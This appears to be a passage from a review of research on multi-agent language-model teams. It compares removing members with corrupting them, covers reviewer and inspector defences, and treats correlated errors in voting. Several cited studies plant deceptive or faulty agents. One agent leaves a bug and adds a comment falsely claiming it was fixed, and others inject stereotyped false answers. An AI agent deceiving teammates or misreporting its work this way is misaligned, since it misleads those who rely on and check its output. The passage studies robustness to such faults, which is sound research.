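When a StarCraft team loses a marine, the others can still shoot. A programming team that loses its only coder may produce nothing. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, removed members from teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents. Teams scored little or nothing without the coder in a programming task, or without the orchestrator, the member that hands out the work in some of the teams. In an office task, two members had the same role and the second added nothing. Removing the most dispensable member from the office teams even raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. (Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for.)

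A tester should therefore remove each member twice, once leaving the role empty and once giving its duties to another member. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a test of the second kind, in which the orchestrator of a data-analysis team took over the missing specialist's duties. The team without its analyst still lost 76% to 100% of comparisons with the full team, depending on the model.

Asking a model to predict the effect of removing a member takes less work than running the team without that member, but the predictions are unreliable. In a planning task, Lu and colleagues found that they were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of these errors, the model predicted success but the team failed.

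### One faulty member, with and without a reviewer

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member faulty in each of six existing systems, which had two to five members and were built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the member's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or inserted errors into a fifth of the lines in each of its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging other models' answers.

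On a scale of 0 to 100, average scores fell by 23.7 in chains, 10.5 in teams where everyone talks to everyone, and 5.5 in hierarchies. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, without explaining the difference.) The teams also differed in more than structure. One of the two chains handled only programming, where scores fell by 22.6, compared with 4.7 in translation. That chain also had a single coder, while the judge in one of the hierarchies heard two members debate the same question.

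The single-coder chain shows what the fault cost and how much two kinds of review recovered:

| Defence | Nobody faulty | Coder's instructions rewritten | Errors inserted into coder's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Members told to challenge each other | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Extra inspector corrects every message | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

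Together, the two defences recovered 96% of the loss in one case and 93% in the other. The small differences in the first column are within the noise for 164 programming problems. The inspector adds at least one model call per message, and it can rewrite every other agent's messages. The tests didn't include a corrupted inspector, so they don't show how much damage one could do. The models are also old, and newer ones may lose less or recover more.

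A corrupted message can also persuade teammates to accept an error. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a member left a bug in its code and added a comment saying it had fixed the bug. Its teammate approved the code, and this trick could mislead all six systems. But some inserted errors improved the result. A conspicuous error prompted a teammate to ask for a correction, and the faulty member then repaired an older bug as well. A test that uses only obvious errors can therefore make a team look more robust than it is.

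*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) gives the clearest sign that corruption can be worse than removal. Six models in two layers produced answers, and a seventh combined them. One deceptive member in the last layer before the combining model cut the team's win rate from 60.2% to 54.1%. With a stronger model as the deceiver, the team could do worse than the combining model alone, in which case removing the other six would have improved the result.

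### Where the false answer enters

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) built teams from five copies of one model. The members made yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a patient would return to hospital. The researchers replaced some members' answers with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, each with a stereotyped justification, and counted how many later decisions changed.

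With the model Qwen3-8B, replacing one to three of the five answers in a majority-vote team barely changed the members' later decisions, while replacing four changed 10% to 12% of them. In a star-shaped team, replacing the central member's answer changed about 27% of the others' decisions, while replacing up to three of the outer members' answers changed almost nothing. In a chain, replacing the first member's answer changed about 25% of the second member's decisions.

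The voting teams faced an easy test because each replaced member answered normally again after one round, and every member had access to the whole case. A member that kept giving false reports about facts only it had access to might do much more harm.

One result suggests also testing a corrupted member placed two steps before the member whose decision is measured. In a ring where the first member spoke again at the end, its final decision changed in 14% of cases when the member just before it gave the false answer, and in 28% when the false answer came from one step further back. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that a blunt stereotype is easier to reject when it comes directly from the corrupted member than after an honest member has paraphrased it.

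### Lost messages and corrupted messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to directly comparing lost and corrupted members, although it disrupted messages instead of whole members. In matched runs of 100 web, office and programming tasks, a worker's evidence either never arrived or arrived altered. The researchers compared a chain, a supervisor with one worker, and a chain with a second path taking the worker's evidence straight to the final decision-maker.

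Across all faults, the team with the second path succeeded 53.0% of the time, and each of the others about 3%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since some tasks counted a correct answer as a failure if it lacked the required evidence. The team with a supervisor did no better than the chain, which suggests that Huang and colleagues' hierarchies did well because several members worked on the same question, not because one of them was in charge.

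The second path raised success by 66.5 points when the evidence was lost, but by only about 42 points when it was corrupted. The decision-maker still has one good copy after a loss, whereas corruption may leave it with two versions that disagree and no way to tell which is true.

Corruption did more harm than loss on some tasks and less on others. With the second path in place, teams working on Reddit tasks succeeded at least 92.7% of the time after a loss but failed 66.7% of the time after a corruption. On software repairs, corruption caused 3.1% of runs to fail, while loss caused up to 21%. These figures may not cover exactly the same runs. The corruptions weren't chosen to do the most damage, so the results don't contradict the rule that the worst corruption is at least as harmful as a loss.

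Lost messages were much easier to notice than corrupted or incomplete ones. Among failures with complete records, none caused by lost evidence went unnoticed at the time, compared with 26.3% of those caused by corrupted content and 76.2% of those caused by messages with parts missing. A tester should include incomplete messages as a separate kind of fault.

The two kinds of fault also needed different repairs. Resending messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 68% of 106 failures, and checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 32%. Checking helped only while the team could still reach an unaffected source. Fetching evidence again only after a failed check, instead of every time, reduced web requests in fault-free runs by 13% to 15%.

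### Limited context as partial observability

A language model's input is limited to its context, the text it can process at once, which includes its instructions and the messages it has received. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tests whether teams can combine information split among their members, using hidden-profile tasks from social psychology. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. No member can find the answer alone, but a single model with all the facts can.

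Human groups tend to discuss the facts that several people share and neglect those that only one person knows. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models reproduce many such failures. This is a problem for the defence that votes over subsets of messages, which also tends to neglect facts that only one member knows.

Facts also get lost as members pass them on. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked planted pieces of information through teams of GPT-4.1 mini agents. Between 96% and 100% survived when members could contact each other directly, but only 78% survived in a branching team and 50% in one where several branches merged. A tester should measure this loss in a team with no corrupted members, or it will look like damage from an attack.

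Tasks without hidden facts can make a team look very tolerant of corruption. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model teams often coped with a larger share of faulty members than the classical limit of just under one third. That limit comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which the generals can't check an order for themselves. The tests in the paper included school mathematics problems, which an honest member can solve without relying on the others.

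### Why nine copies are not nine votes

The nine scouts were reliable as a group because their mistakes were independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The table keeps each honest scout right 80% of the time and changes only how far their mistakes coincide:

| Honest scouts' mistakes | All nine honest | Four missing | Four report the opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
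| Independent | 98.0% | 94.2% | 32.8% |
| One case in ten misleads everyone; otherwise independent | 89.9% | 89.0% | 49.9% |
| Always identical | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

In the middle row, one case in ten misleads every scout, so the team gets it wrong however it votes. In the other nine, each scout is right with probability 8/9 and the full team's majority vote is right with probability 0.9986, which makes the team's overall accuracy 0.9 × 0.9986 ≈ 0.899. When the scouts all make identical mistakes, the full team is no more accurate than a single scout.

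The values in the last column rise because honest scouts that always agree can outvote any minority. But a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive them all, and the corrupted members would then no longer be a minority.

Real copies are close to the bottom row. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models check facts, mathematics and code. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00 (the mean was 0.84), and a vote of three brought almost no gain. Between openly available models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. In Li and Hai's model, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters that are each right with probability p is

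Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where ρ is the correlation and Φ is the normal distribution function used for smoothing. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, even an endless panel is wrong 14% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same effect in nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. If k voters' errors have an average correlation φ, they are worth about

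k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent voters. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Five judges already provided 90% of the independence of nine, so the last four mostly added cost.

Choosing better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote can't be right when every member is wrong. All 67 models in one test failed the same 5.2% of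 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. A tester should therefore compare a team's score with that of its best single member, as well as with the team's own normal score.

### The missing paired experiment

None of these studies removes and corrupts the same members on the same tasks. An experiment that does so could run as follows:

1. Take hidden-profile tasks and prepare two versions of each, one with the facts split among the members and one in which everyone sees everything.
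2. Choose a member and run every task with the full team, with the member gone and its role empty, with its duties given to a teammate, and with the member present but corrupted.
3. Try both honest mistakes at a fixed rate and persuasive falsehoods from an adversary that has practised against the same team on other tasks. Lee and colleagues, in their work on Byzantine faults in language-model teams, treat the two as indistinguishable to teammates, but the damage may differ greatly.
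4. Repeat this for every member and every pair, with copies of one model and with a mixture of models.
5. Count correct, wrong and missing decisions separately, along with the tokens used. In the agreement game of *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), most failures were failures to decide at all.

Two hundred tasks would be enough to detect a fairly modest gap in success rate between removal and corruption. If the two led to different outcomes on a fifth of the tasks, a 10-percentage-point gap would be more than three standard errors.

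The two versions of each task would also help explain the gap. If corruption does more harm than removal only when the facts are split among members, the likely cause is that members have to rely on claims they can't check. If it also does more harm when every member sees all the facts, the corrupted member is talking its teammates out of conclusions they could have reached alone, and giving them more information won't be enough to protect them.
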